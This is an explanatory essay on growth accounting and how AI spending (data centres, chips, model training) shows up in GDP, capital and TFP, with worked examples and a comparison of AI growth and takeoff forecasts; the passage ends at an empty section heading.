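# Where AI appears in growth accounting, and what that means for takeoff forecasts

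## How growth accounting works, and why forecasters of AI use it

Growth accounting splits the growth of an economy's output into the part due to more labour, the part due to more capital (machines, buildings, software and other lasting assets) and a remainder that neither explains. Economists call the remainder total factor productivity, or TFP, and often read it as a rough gauge of technical progress. Robert Solow gave the method its theoretical basis in 1957. Statistical agencies now publish the results routinely, and economists use them to explain why growth is faster in some decades and countries than in others.

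Spending on artificial intelligence can show up in any of these parts, or in none of them, depending on who buys the AI, how the seller delivers it and how statisticians measure its price. Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from a few hundredths of a percentage point a year to growth at ten times today's rate, and every forecaster assumes, openly or not, that AI will change some part of the accounts. An economist who expects AI to appear as capital and one who expects it to appear as TFP can look at the same economy and disagree about whether AI has affected growth yet.

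### The equation and its weights

The basic equation is short:

growth of output = capital share × growth of capital + labour share × growth of labour + growth of TFP

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is the rest. If the capital share is 0.4 and the labour share is 0.6, then capital growth of 3 percent contributes 1.2 percentage points to output growth, and labour growth of 1 percent contributes 0.6. If output grows by 2.8 percent, the remaining 1.0 point is TFP growth.

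Living standards depend on output per hour more than on output, so economists usually subtract the growth of hours from both sides:

growth of output per hour = capital share × growth of capital per hour + growth of TFP

The capital term measures the contribution of capital deepening, an increase in equipment per hour of work. In the example, it is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points, and adding the 1.0 point from TFP gives 1.8. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in the handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, adds a term for labour composition, which rises when hours shift towards more skilled and experienced workers. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009), a survey of the field, reports that output per unit of labour in US private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2007, and that TFP accounted for 58 percent of the increase.

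The weights come from an argument about hiring. A firm in a competitive market hires workers until one more hour of labour brings in just what it costs. The wage then equals the value of what that hour produces, so labour's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 percent. The same goes for capital. The argument depends on competitive markets and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Under constant returns, the shares add up to one.

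Solow's method needs only prices and quantities, so nobody has to know the shape of the economy's production function, the formula that turns inputs into output. The drawback, as Hulten puts it, is that the estimates are "local" to the path the economy has actually followed. Today's shares show how output responds to slightly more capital or labour in an economy like today's. They are much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do most of the work, which is what many AI forecasts are about.

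### What statisticians have to measure

Each term in the equation hides a measurement problem, and four concepts do most of the work in the chapters on AI that follow.

Capital services are the yearly flow of use that a firm gets from its assets. A firm buys a server once and uses it for years, so statisticians do not count the purchase as that year's capital input. They add up past investment, subtract what has worn out or become obsolete, and estimate the flow of use from what remains.

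User cost is the price of that flow. Most firms own the capital they use, so statisticians can't observe a rent and have to compute one. They add depreciation to the return the owner requires, then subtract any gain in the asset's price. Suppose a server costs 100, its owner requires a 10 percent return, it depreciates by 20 percent a year, and the price of servers falls by 10 percent a year. Its user cost is 10 + 20 + 10, or 40. An office building with the same price and required return, but with 3 percent depreciation and a price rising by 2 percent a year, has a user cost of 11. A dollar of servers therefore gets more than three times the weight of a dollar of offices in capital input.

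Intermediate consumption covers the goods and services that a firm buys and uses up in production, such as electricity, steel or legal advice. Statisticians subtract these purchases from the firm's output to get its value added, and the sum of value added across the economy is GDP. Without the subtraction, they would count steel once at the mill and again in a car made from it.

A deflator is a price index that converts spending into a real quantity. If spending on computers stays flat while the index falls by half, the real quantity has doubled. A quality-adjusted deflator counts a quality improvement at the same price as a price cut, so a chip that does twice the work for the same money counts as two of the old chips. Hulten calls this "better is more". For products that improve as fast as AI chips do, the choice of deflator can affect the real quantity more than the spending figures do.

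### Two units of AI spending, recorded three ways

An invented example shows how much depends on how the accounts record AI. An economy has a GDP of 100, and its hours and ordinary capital never change. From year 1 on, some workers and machines that used to make ordinary goods worth 2 a year supply AI worth 2 a year instead.

Suppose GDP is 100 and firms spend 2 on an AI service that they use up within the year, such as automated drafting of letters. Other output falls by 2 as resources move to producing the service, and rises by 2 as firms use it. Statisticians subtract the service as intermediate consumption, so GDP stays at 100, with capital and TFP unchanged. If the service instead added 3 to the output of the firms that bought it, GDP would be 101 and TFP would rise by 1 percent. The service therefore raises measured GDP only by the amount it adds beyond its price, and growth accounting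 records that gain as TFP.

Now suppose the AI is a lasting asset, say a custom system that goes into use the year after firms build it, and that statisticians record it as investment. In year 1 the economy makes 98 of ordinary goods and 2 of AI investment, so GDP is 100. With a required return of 10 percent, depreciation of 20 percent and a steady price, the system's services are worth 0.6 in year 2, and GDP is 100.6. All of that growth appears as a contribution from capital. The stock then grows toward 10, the level at which the yearly investment of 2 only replaces what wears out.

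In the last case, firms build the same system but nobody records it as an asset, so the books show 2 of running costs and nothing in return.

| Year | Service used up: GDP | TFP | Recorded asset: GDP | AI capital in use | TFP | Unrecorded asset: GDP | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100.6 | 2.0 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
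| 3 | 100 | 100 | 101.1 | 3.6 | 100 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 102.0 | 6.7 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Long run | 100 | 100 | 103 | 10 | 100 | 101 | 101 |

(TFP is an index, with year 0 set at 100.)

When the asset is left out of the accounts, measured TFP falls by 2 percent in year 1 and then rises for years, even though efficiency never changes. It rises because the system's services increase output while recorded inputs stay constant. Economists call this path the productivity J-curve. In the long run, measured TFP growth returns to its true value of zero, but the measured level remains 1 percent too high.

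*Intangible Capital, TFP Growth and Green Shoots in New Productivity Data*, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, gives the general rule for output. Measured growth is too low by the unrecorded investment's share of GDP times the gap between its growth and the growth of everything else. Unrecorded investment therefore distorts growth figures little while it keeps pace with the economy, and a lot when it surges. If it made up 2 percent of GDP and grew by 50 percent in a year when the rest grew by 2 percent, measured growth would be almost one percentage point too low. The missing output lowers measured TFP growth, but the missing input raises it, so the net error in TFP can have either sign.

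Sytsma's 2025 RAND Corporation paper, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends $100 million on building its own AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff. Statisticians count the factory as investment but much of the AI project as operating cost. They have changed such classifications before. For decades the US accounts treated research and development as an intermediate expense, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts it as capital, along with software.

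### Why the split is not a statement of causes

A growth account attributes some growth to investment and some to technology, but these amounts don't measure how much growth each one caused, because technology is one of the reasons firms invest.

Suppose TFP grows by 1 percent a year and the labour share is 0.6. Better technology raises the return on new equipment, so firms buy more of it, and in the long run capital per worker grows at the same rate, g, as output per worker. The equation then becomes g = 1 + 0.4 × g, so 0.6 × g = 1, and g is about 1.67 percent. A statistician would report 1.00 point of TFP and 0.67 of capital deepening. But the capital deepening depends on TFP growth and would eventually stop without it, since each further machine per worker adds less than the one before. The split therefore doesn't show that investment independently produced two fifths of the growth. Hulten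 describes a version of the residual that attributes the whole 1.67 points to technology. It equals the ordinary residual divided by the labour share.

In *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) likewise describe investment in physical, intangible and human capital as largely a result of TFP growth. For example, when equipment makers' TFP grows, equipment becomes cheaper and their customers buy more of it. The paper adds that policy also affects how strongly investment responds, so TFP growth alone doesn't determine investment.

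Capital investment can also raise TFP. In the growth models of Paul Romer and Robert Lucas, one firm's investment produces knowledge that other firms pick up for free, and growth accounting counts those gains in the residual. AI blurs the categories further. Sytsma points out that new AI equipment may lead workers to learn skills and change tasks, which the statistics would then count as better labour.

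The split is still useful, but a forecast of 1 point of extra TFP growth and a forecast of 1.67 points of extra growth in output per worker can be the same forecast.

### Criticisms and replies

The best-known criticism of growth accounting dates from 1956, when Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance". It includes whatever the other terms leave out, such as better management, economies of scale, workers moving to more productive firms, and mistakes in the data. It also reflects idle capacity. In a recession, factories run below capacity, but the statistics largely go on counting their capital as if it were fully used, so measured TFP falls even if technology hasn't changed.

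Better measurement reduces the unexplained part of growth to some extent. When Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel added a broad list of intangible assets to the US accounts for 1995 to 2003, including research, brands and organisational know-how, estimated TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector fell from 1.42 to 1.08 percent a year. That change came from revising the accounts alone, which is a reason not to treat a rise or fall of a few tenths of a point in TFP growth as conclusive evidence about AI.

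A deeper objection is that much technical change is embodied in new capital. A firm that doesn't invest in new machines doesn't get the technology inside them, so "more capital" and "better technology" are no longer separate. Growth accountants respond by measuring capital in units of efficiency, so a better machine counts as more machines. The correction can be large. Hulten reports that it raised the measured growth of the equipment stock in US manufacturing between 1949 and 1983 from 4.37 to 7.28 percent a year. It is only as good as the quality-adjusted deflators behind it, and it does more to move progress between capital and TFP than to settle where progress belongs. For example, a faster chip raises TFP at the company that makes it and capital input at the company that buys it.

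Market power also causes a problem. If a seller charges well above cost, income shares no longer measure how output responds to inputs. Economists can estimate those responses statistically instead, but the results then depend on the formula they assume, and Hulten is not convinced that this is more accurate overall.

Solow was relaxed about most of this. He opened his 1957 article by admitting that talking about a single production function for a whole economy takes more than a "willing suspension of disbelief". Thirty years later, in his Nobel lecture, he asked only that people accept the results as a qualitative truth and perhaps a guide to orders of magnitude. He also called overinterpretation the endemic vice of the trade. That seems about right, since growth accounting is good at showing that a claim about growth does not add up but much less good at proving why growth happened.

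### Takeoff, explosive growth and the spread of forecasts

People who write about advanced AI use "takeoff" to mean a shift from today's growth in world output, about 3 percent a year, to much faster growth. Older definitions classified takeoffs by how long they lasted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme the research project AI Impacts summarises, called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. These definitions don't specify what has to happen in that time.

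In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if GDP doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent, so even a "slow" takeoff involves growth that no large economy has sustained. Critics doubt that GDP is a good measure of takeoff, because AI might advance gradually yet barely affect output until late, as the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues.

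Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses a simpler threshold. It defines explosive growth as world GDP growing by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. A world that settled just above that rate without first having a one-year doubling would therefore have had a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense and explosive growth in Davidson's. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

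Most economists' forecasts for AI are far below these thresholds. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists fourteen forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025. The lowest is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add 0.07 points a year to TFP growth over ten years. He relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a gain in one activity counts in proportion to that activity's weight in the economy. The Penn Wharton Budget Model forecasts 0.15 points, and economists at the IMF forecast 0.2 for Europe. Researchers at the OECD expect 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP for the United States, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.68 to 1.3 points of productivity, and Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points of labour productivity once adoption is widespread. The highest forecasts are 18 percent, from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in a scenario of full automation within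 twenty years, and 30 percent, from the research group Epoch AI's GATE model.

Averaging the forecasts in this list would be a mistake, because some measure TFP, some output per hour and some GDP. The OECD team's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP, for example, become 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity once induced investment is included. The figures of 18 and 30 percent are total growth rates, while the others are additions to a baseline. Some of the forecasts also depend on others. The IMF and Penn Wharton figures come from versions of Acemoglu's method and share some of his inputs, so their agreement with him is weak confirmation. Aghion and Bunel used the same kind of formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points, nearly ten times his result. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 points of productivity growth, partly because of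 the Goldman Sachs estimate, and worked out what would follow. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

The growth equation shows what output growth of 30 percent a year would require. With hours fixed, a capital share of 0.4 and TFP growing by 1 percent a year, capital would need to grow by more than 70 percent every year. If capital instead grew only as fast as output, TFP would have to grow by about 18 percent a year, against roughly 1.5 percent in the United States after 1948. Both are hard to believe if the capital and labor shares stay the same. The models that forecast the fastest growth mostly let these shares change. If machines can do nearly all the work, the capital share approaches one, and output can then grow about as fast as the stock of machines.

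## Data centres and chips: the US building boom of 2025 and 2026

Most capital spending on AI goes to data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together had capital spending of $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. These worldwide totals include some warehouses and offices, but the total was flat between 2022 and 2023, so nearly all of the increase dates from the AI boom.

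A data centre affects growth statistics twice. Its purchase is part of demand and counts in that quarter's GDP. Once the servers are running, they are part of the capital stock and help produce output for as long as they last. People who say AI is holding up the US economy usually mean the purchase, but growth accounting and any takeoff forecast depend on what the servers produce afterwards.

### From the invoice to GDP

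In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate the cost of a typical unit of a modern data centre. A server rack with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips costs about $3 million. Housing it costs another $1.5 million: $0.53 million for electrical systems, $0.38 million for cooling, $0.24 million for the building, $0.12 million for land and the rest for other items.

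The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, counts a data centre's server racks as "computers and peripheral equipment", part of business equipment investment. It counts the building as structures, and splits the power and cooling systems between equipment and structures. Land does not count as investment because nobody produced it. If a cloud company owns the racks and rents them to an AI developer, the cloud company records the investment and the developer records a running cost.

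GDP measures what a country produces, but investment also includes goods that firms buy from abroad, so statisticians subtract imports. If the rack comes from Mexico and everything else is American, investment rises by about $4.4 million, imports rise by $3 million, and GDP rises by the remaining $1.4 million. Buying a foreign server doesn't shrink American output, because the subtraction only removes a sum already counted in investment.

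Part of the import price of a rack of Nvidia chips is income for an American company, though, because Nvidia designs the chips in the United States and pays factories in Asia to make them. GDP includes that income only if the accounts record it as an export of services, and Carpinelli and colleagues warn that some of it may be left out.

### How much the boom added to demand

In the first three quarters of 2025, US investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent, and imports of computers and parts grew at 236, 47 and 24 percent. Carpinelli and colleagues found that investment in information technology, including software, added more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth in the first quarter before they subtracted imports, and almost 0.3 points after. Net of imports, it added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Consumer spending added 0.4, 1.7 and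 2.4 points in the three quarters.

Economists at the Bank of Italy conclude that technology investment net of imports accounted for around 20 percent of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Their quarterly figures imply 15 percent, since the three contributions add up to 1.1 points out of a total of 7.5. In the data they used, the economy shrank at a rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter, but the BEA now estimates growth of 0.1 percent, according to the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. When growth is close to zero, small revisions can change an investment category's share of it a lot. Even so, the import adjustment clearly makes a large difference. The investment bank Evercore ISI put the AI boom's share of growth in the first half of 2025 at 70 percent without the adjustment, and got results close to those of the Bank of Italy economists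 with it.

Counting GDP by industry gives a larger share. Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer services together produced about 40 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. This method needs no import adjustment, because value added excludes bought-in parts. But it includes everything those industries sell, from web hosting to office software, so it is a less direct measure of the building boom.

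The national accounts have no separate line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), combines software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade. This total added meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, but its contribution varied by quarter as imports rose and fell. One way to separate AI from ordinary office computers is to extend the pre-2023 trend and count anything above it as AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen warn that this method becomes less reliable each year because other things change too.

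In the latest figures, AI imports appear to offset nearly all of AI investment's contribution to GDP growth. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for that quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent and software at 9.6 percent. The revised figures for both AI investment and AI imports were higher, and Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that their contributions were about equal in size. His investment figure excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work.

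Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 points from growth that quarter. The Russian newspaper presents this as AI investment slowing the economy, which is a misreading, because the accounts subtract imports only to offset their inclusion elsewhere in GDP. It also reports that importers were hurrying to beat a 15 percent tariff due on 4 December. If some of the chips were still in warehouses at the end of September, the accounts would count them as inventories and not as computers. Comparing computer investment with computer imports would then understate what the boom added, and a single quarter is weak evidence in any case.

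In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the buildout and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Adding the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to 0.6 percent. The model includes the response of interest rates, which rise when demand is strong and hold back housing and other investment. It leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and Furman cautions that it is only one model. Economists at the University of Hawaiʻi also found that the country would be growing more slowly without the boom but would not be in recession, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026).

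### Rising chip prices

Price changes complicate all these figures. Computers had been getting cheaper for decades, but in the third quarter of 2026 their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). Real investment growth of 37.4 percent therefore corresponds to growth of about 55 percent in dollars. Because part of the increase in spending reflects higher prices, the companies' spending totals overstate the growth in new computing power.

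Part of the price rise is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) trace it to inputs such as memory chips, for which demand has outrun production. They find that prices for these goods and for software have risen enough to push up headline inflation.

But statisticians may also be missing some improvement in quality. Companies buy AI servers under confidential long-term contracts, and each generation of chips does far more work than the one before. If the official index counts too much of the higher price as inflation, real investment and the capital stock are growing faster than the published figures indicate. A growth accountant would then attribute too little growth to capital and too much to TFP.

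### From servers to capital services

In growth accounting, an imported server rack running in Virginia counts in full as American capital. Subtracting imports cancels most of the boom's contribution to GDP on the demand side, but imports are not subtracted from the capital stock, although the country still has to pay for the rack with exports or by borrowing abroad.

The relevant quantity is now the yearly flow of use, weighted by its share of income. In an invented example, an economy with a GDP of 100 spends 0.5 a year on servers. The servers last about four years, so a quarter of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, the rate Wachter and Wachter use. Spending 0.5 a year keeps the stock steady at 2. With a required return of 10 percent, depreciation of 25 percent and steady prices, the user cost is 35 percent of a server's value. The servers' share of income is therefore 35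 percent of 2, or 0.7 percent of GDP.

Suppose a boom triples spending on servers to 1.5 a year and spending stays there. Suppose also, for the moment, that every additional server earns as much as the existing ones. By the end of the first year the stock has grown by 50 percent, to 3. Once the new servers are in use, this increase contributes 0.7 percent × 50 percent, or 0.35 percentage points, to growth.

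| Year | Spending on servers | Stock at year end | Growth of stock | Contribution to GDP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 25% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 15% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Long run | 1.5 | 6.0 | 0% | 0 |

(Contributions reach GDP in the following year, when the servers go into use.)

On the demand side, investment adds 1.0 to GDP in year 1, before subtracting imports, and then adds nothing more to growth because spending has stopped rising. On the supply side, the boost to growth comes more slowly and then fades. The servers eventually produce 2.1 a year, up from 0.7 before the boom, so GDP is 1.4 higher.

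Most of that gain goes to replacing servers. A stock of 6 loses 1.5 a year to depreciation, which equals all of the spending. The economy now spends 1.0 more on servers each year than it used to and produces 1.4 more output, which leaves only 0.4 for people to consume or invest elsewhere. GDP is gross of depreciation, so it counts all 1.4. With a service life of six years, the same boom would leave 0.6.

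Servers lose value much faster than buildings. If firms spend an extra 1.0 a year for five years on offices that lose 3 percent of their value a year, then stop, offices worth about 4.0 remain five years later. The same spending on servers leaves 0.7. Railways and fibre-optic cable kept their value for decades after their booms ended, but AI chips will not. Wachter and Wachter estimate that in 2022 the five big technology firms accounted for 3.3 percent of US private fixed investment but only 0.9 percent of the capital stock, and the whole gap comes from faster depreciation. Trained models have even shorter lives, because better ones soon replace them.

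How long AI chips last is disputed. Heat damages them and new designs quickly make them obsolete, but Carpinelli and colleagues point out that older chips can move to less demanding work.

By their figures, the chips may also earn far more than the textbook user cost. In October 2025, cloud companies asked between $6.6 million and $10.1 million for a year's use of a rack that cost $4.5 million to install. That is at least 147 percent of the rack's cost, compared with the textbook 35 percent. List prices overstate what the chips earn, because large customers get discounts, some racks stand idle, and the rent also pays for software and staff. But if chips earn even half as much, a growth accountant who gives them a weight of 35 percent will understate their contribution and count some of their output as TFP. Soto and colleagues warn more generally that growth accounts may misattribute AI's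 gains between capital deepening and TFP.

### Why a spending boom alone is not a takeoff

The example is favourable to the boom because it assumes that the sixth unit of servers earns as much as the second. Forecasters who keep capital's share of income fixed assume instead that returns fall as capital accumulates. If servers always receive 0.7 percent of income, tripling their stock multiplies output by 3 to the power 0.007, a gain of about 0.8 percent rather than 1.4 percent. Replacement still costs an extra 1.0 a year, so the economy ends up slightly worse off than if it had not built the data centres.

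The same logic applies to the capital stock as a whole. If a country raises investment from 20 to 30 percent of output and keeps it there, and capital's share stays at 0.4, output per worker grows faster at first. But returns fall as the stock grows, while replacement costs rise in proportion to it. In the standard growth model, output per worker settles 31 percent above its old path, because 1.5 to the power 0.4/0.6 is 1.31, and growth returns to its old rate. This takes decades, and the entire gain equals about a year and a half of growth at 19 percent, the rate at which output doubles in four years.

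Projecting the spending figures forward therefore doesn't produce a takeoff. Growth stays high only if TFP keeps rising or if capital's share rises as machines take over people's work. The boom accounts for a lot of demand but has so far had little effect on output per hour, which partly answers the question of whether AI is "already" driving growth. Carollo and colleagues find that the recent pickup in US productivity mostly has causes that predate generative AI.

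### Inferring growth from the size of the investment

Wachter and Wachter use the spending figures differently, to estimate the productivity that firms building data centres expect. If the data centres would lose money at today's productivity, the firms must expect it to be higher.

The model has two sectors, AI and everything else, and capital's share is fixed at one third in both. A firm in the AI sector builds until the last dollar of capital earns just its user cost. Under these assumptions, the best capital stock is proportional to productivity, so a firm that wants 2.7 times as much capital as before must believe its productivity is 2.7 times as high. The required return cancels out of this ratio.

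Before the boom, the five firms spent $155 billion a year. If that only replaced a quarter of their capital each year, their capital stock was $620 billion. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that stock. In the model, the firms replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year and expand to the stock they now want, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. The larger stock is therefore (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7, times the old one.

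The AI sector starts at about 3 percent of output, so a rise of this size adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. In a growth account, roughly two thirds of the added GDP would appear as TFP and one third as capital deepening. The size of the investment serves here as evidence of a productivity gain that statisticians have not yet measured.

For 2029 and 2030, the model then gives each year a 50 percent chance of another productivity jump of the same size.

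| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average per year, 2024–2030 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 8.3 |

Even the highest scenario averages well below the 19 percent a year of a slow takeoff. After 2030, the assumed chance of a jump is 4 percent each year, which gives the AI sector expected growth of about 7 percent a year. Growth in the whole economy approaches that rate as the AI sector comes to make up most of it.

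Even the moderate figure is many times larger than Acemoglu's forecast, and the paper's central inference is reasonable, because people who spend this much of their companies' money probably expect a return. But the investment is evidence only of what managers believe, and managers can be wrong, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed for years. If AI turns out to be worth less than its builders think, the 5 percent figure will be too high.

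A race between the firms would also inflate the estimate, because each might build as if it will win most of the market when only one of them can. The paper responds by running the calculation for each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. I don't think this settles the objection, though the resulting productivity gains range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

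 A company that plans to take its rivals' customers has reason to expand even if productivity in the sector never changes.

Three quarters of the $2,452 billion is spending for 2026 and 2027, and most of that lay ahead when the paper came out in June 2026. The figure for 2026 is a forecast, and the $1,090 billion for 2027 is the paper's estimate, since no firm had given formal guidance. If spending in 2027 fell back to its 2025 level, the same formula would give a productivity gain of 2.0 times instead of 2.7. The paper also doesn't adjust spending for inflation, on the grounds that general inflation is small next to the growth in spending. That is harder to defend when computer prices are rising 13 percent a year.

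Investment may also understate what managers expect, if they are cautious or if a firm with market power holds back capacity to keep prices high. The 2022 baseline includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, so the original stock of AI capital was smaller than $620 billion and the jump from it was larger.

The spending data support, at most, the 5 percent, and the higher scenarios have much less to do with investment. The authors assume both the size of each further jump and the 50 percent chance of another one, which they chose because it expresses the greatest uncertainty. The 4 percent chance after 2030 comes from share prices. With a required return of 8 percent, the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1 percent implies that dividends will grow by about 7 percent a year, and the authors assign that rate to the AI sector alone.

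## Training a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. Many of the chips in AI data centres are used to train models. In a training run, thousands of chips process an enormous collection of text and other data to produce the model's weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model responds to users. The lab can run the same weights for a year or more, so a training run creates a lasting asset. But labs usually keep the weights and sell only their use, so statisticians have no sale of the weights to record and must estimate how much was invested.

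### Research, software or data

National accountants call training a frontier model own-account investment, because the firm makes an asset for its own use. Statisticians value the model at what it cost in researchers' pay, data and computing. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) sorts firms' spending on AI by what it creates. Software, data and research that a firm produces for itself are investment. Rented computing also counts as investment when the firm uses it to build something durable, such as a model, because the rent is part of the model's cost. Fees for using a finished model in everyday production currently count as intermediate consumption, and most of the cost of reorganising a firm around AI goes unrecorded.

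The rules come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for statistical agencies, which began counting research and development as investment in its 2008 edition. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), a resolution on the new edition, passed without a vote. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a late draft of the new edition's chapter on the digital economy, classifies AI as a special type of software and encourages countries to report it separately within the software total. Coyle and Poquiz, in *Making AI Count*, describe this as introducing AI as a distinct asset, but add that AI investment remains difficult to value. Because countries are not required to report AI separately, forecasters may wait a long time for a comparable series on AI investment.

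The 2025 rules also count data as an asset, whereas the 2008 rules counted databases but not the information in them, as Singh (2025) notes in slides on the revision. Under the UN draft, statisticians should record the value of data separately from the AI's, because one collection of data can train several models. If a lab assembled the data for one model and can't reuse it, statisticians may instead include it in that model's cost. Doing both would count the data twice.

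Carpinelli and colleagues classify model development as research in the US accounts. US statisticians do not yet count companies' own data as an asset. BEA's *Toward Economics Statistics On*, which proposes a method and gives experimental estimates, finds that counting it would have raised average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. According to Bontadini and colleagues, European agencies record software that firms write during research as software, while the US records it as research. GDP is the same either way, but the choice affects how quickly the asset depreciates in the capital stock.

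### One run in three sets of books

Suppose a chip maker sells servers to a cloud company for $150 million. A lab rents them for a year for $60 million and pays its researchers $40 million, so its model costs $100 million. For simplicity, the chip maker and the cloud company buy nothing from other firms, and the data is free.

| Value added, $ million | Whole run recorded | Only salaries recorded | Nothing recorded |
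|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Cloud company | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Lab | 40 | −20 | −60 |
| GDP | 250 | 190 | 150 |

When statisticians record the whole run, the lab produces a model worth 100 and uses 60 of rented computing, so its value added is 40. GDP is 250, the value of the servers plus the model. The rent appears in both the cloud company's output and the cost of the model, but subtracting the lab's purchases removes the double counting. Simply adding up server sales, cloud revenue and training budgets gives 310 instead.

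If nobody reports the run as research, the lab appears to have bought 60 of computing and produced nothing. GDP then loses the full 100, including the 60 that the cloud company earned, because the rent is now an expense with no output to offset it. The middle column shows the case where statisticians count the researchers' pay but miss the rented computing. Bontadini and colleagues point out that agencies would have to identify the relevant part of firms' cloud bills to avoid this.

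Companies routinely treat research as an expense in their published accounts, but this doesn't distort GDP because BEA relies largely on a government survey of firms' research spending. Whether GDP counts a training run as investment therefore depends on whether the lab includes the run, along with the rented computing, in its survey response.

If the servers were imported, GDP would be 150 lower in every column, leaving 100, 40 and 0. The model would still count in full, because the lab made it domestically.

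A company such as Google, which trains models on its own servers, pays no rent for them. Statisticians therefore have to include the servers' depreciation and a return on the money invested in them in the model's cost. Otherwise, the same model would go into the accounts at 40 instead of 100. The UN Statistics Division expects that applying this sum-of-costs method more consistently may have a significant effect on GDP.

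Even correct accounts count some value twice, because GDP doesn't subtract depreciation. If the servers lose a quarter of their value during the year, that loss of 37.5 is in GDP both as part of the servers' full price and as part of the rent included in the model's cost. Net domestic product subtracts the loss and comes to 212.5. ISWGNA (2024), the working group that manages the SNA, recommends growth in net domestic product as the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", used alongside GDP.

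The sums are now large enough to affect national figures. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that AI computing in the United States, valued at rental prices, was worth $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Almost no data exist on how much of it goes to training, and they assume half goes to training and other research. On that assumption, research computing rose from about $45 billion in 2024 to $110 billion in 2025. In an economy of about $30 trillion, missing all of it would understate growth in 2025 by about 0.2 percentage points. The actual error is probably smaller, since labs report some of this spending.

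### What a model is worth

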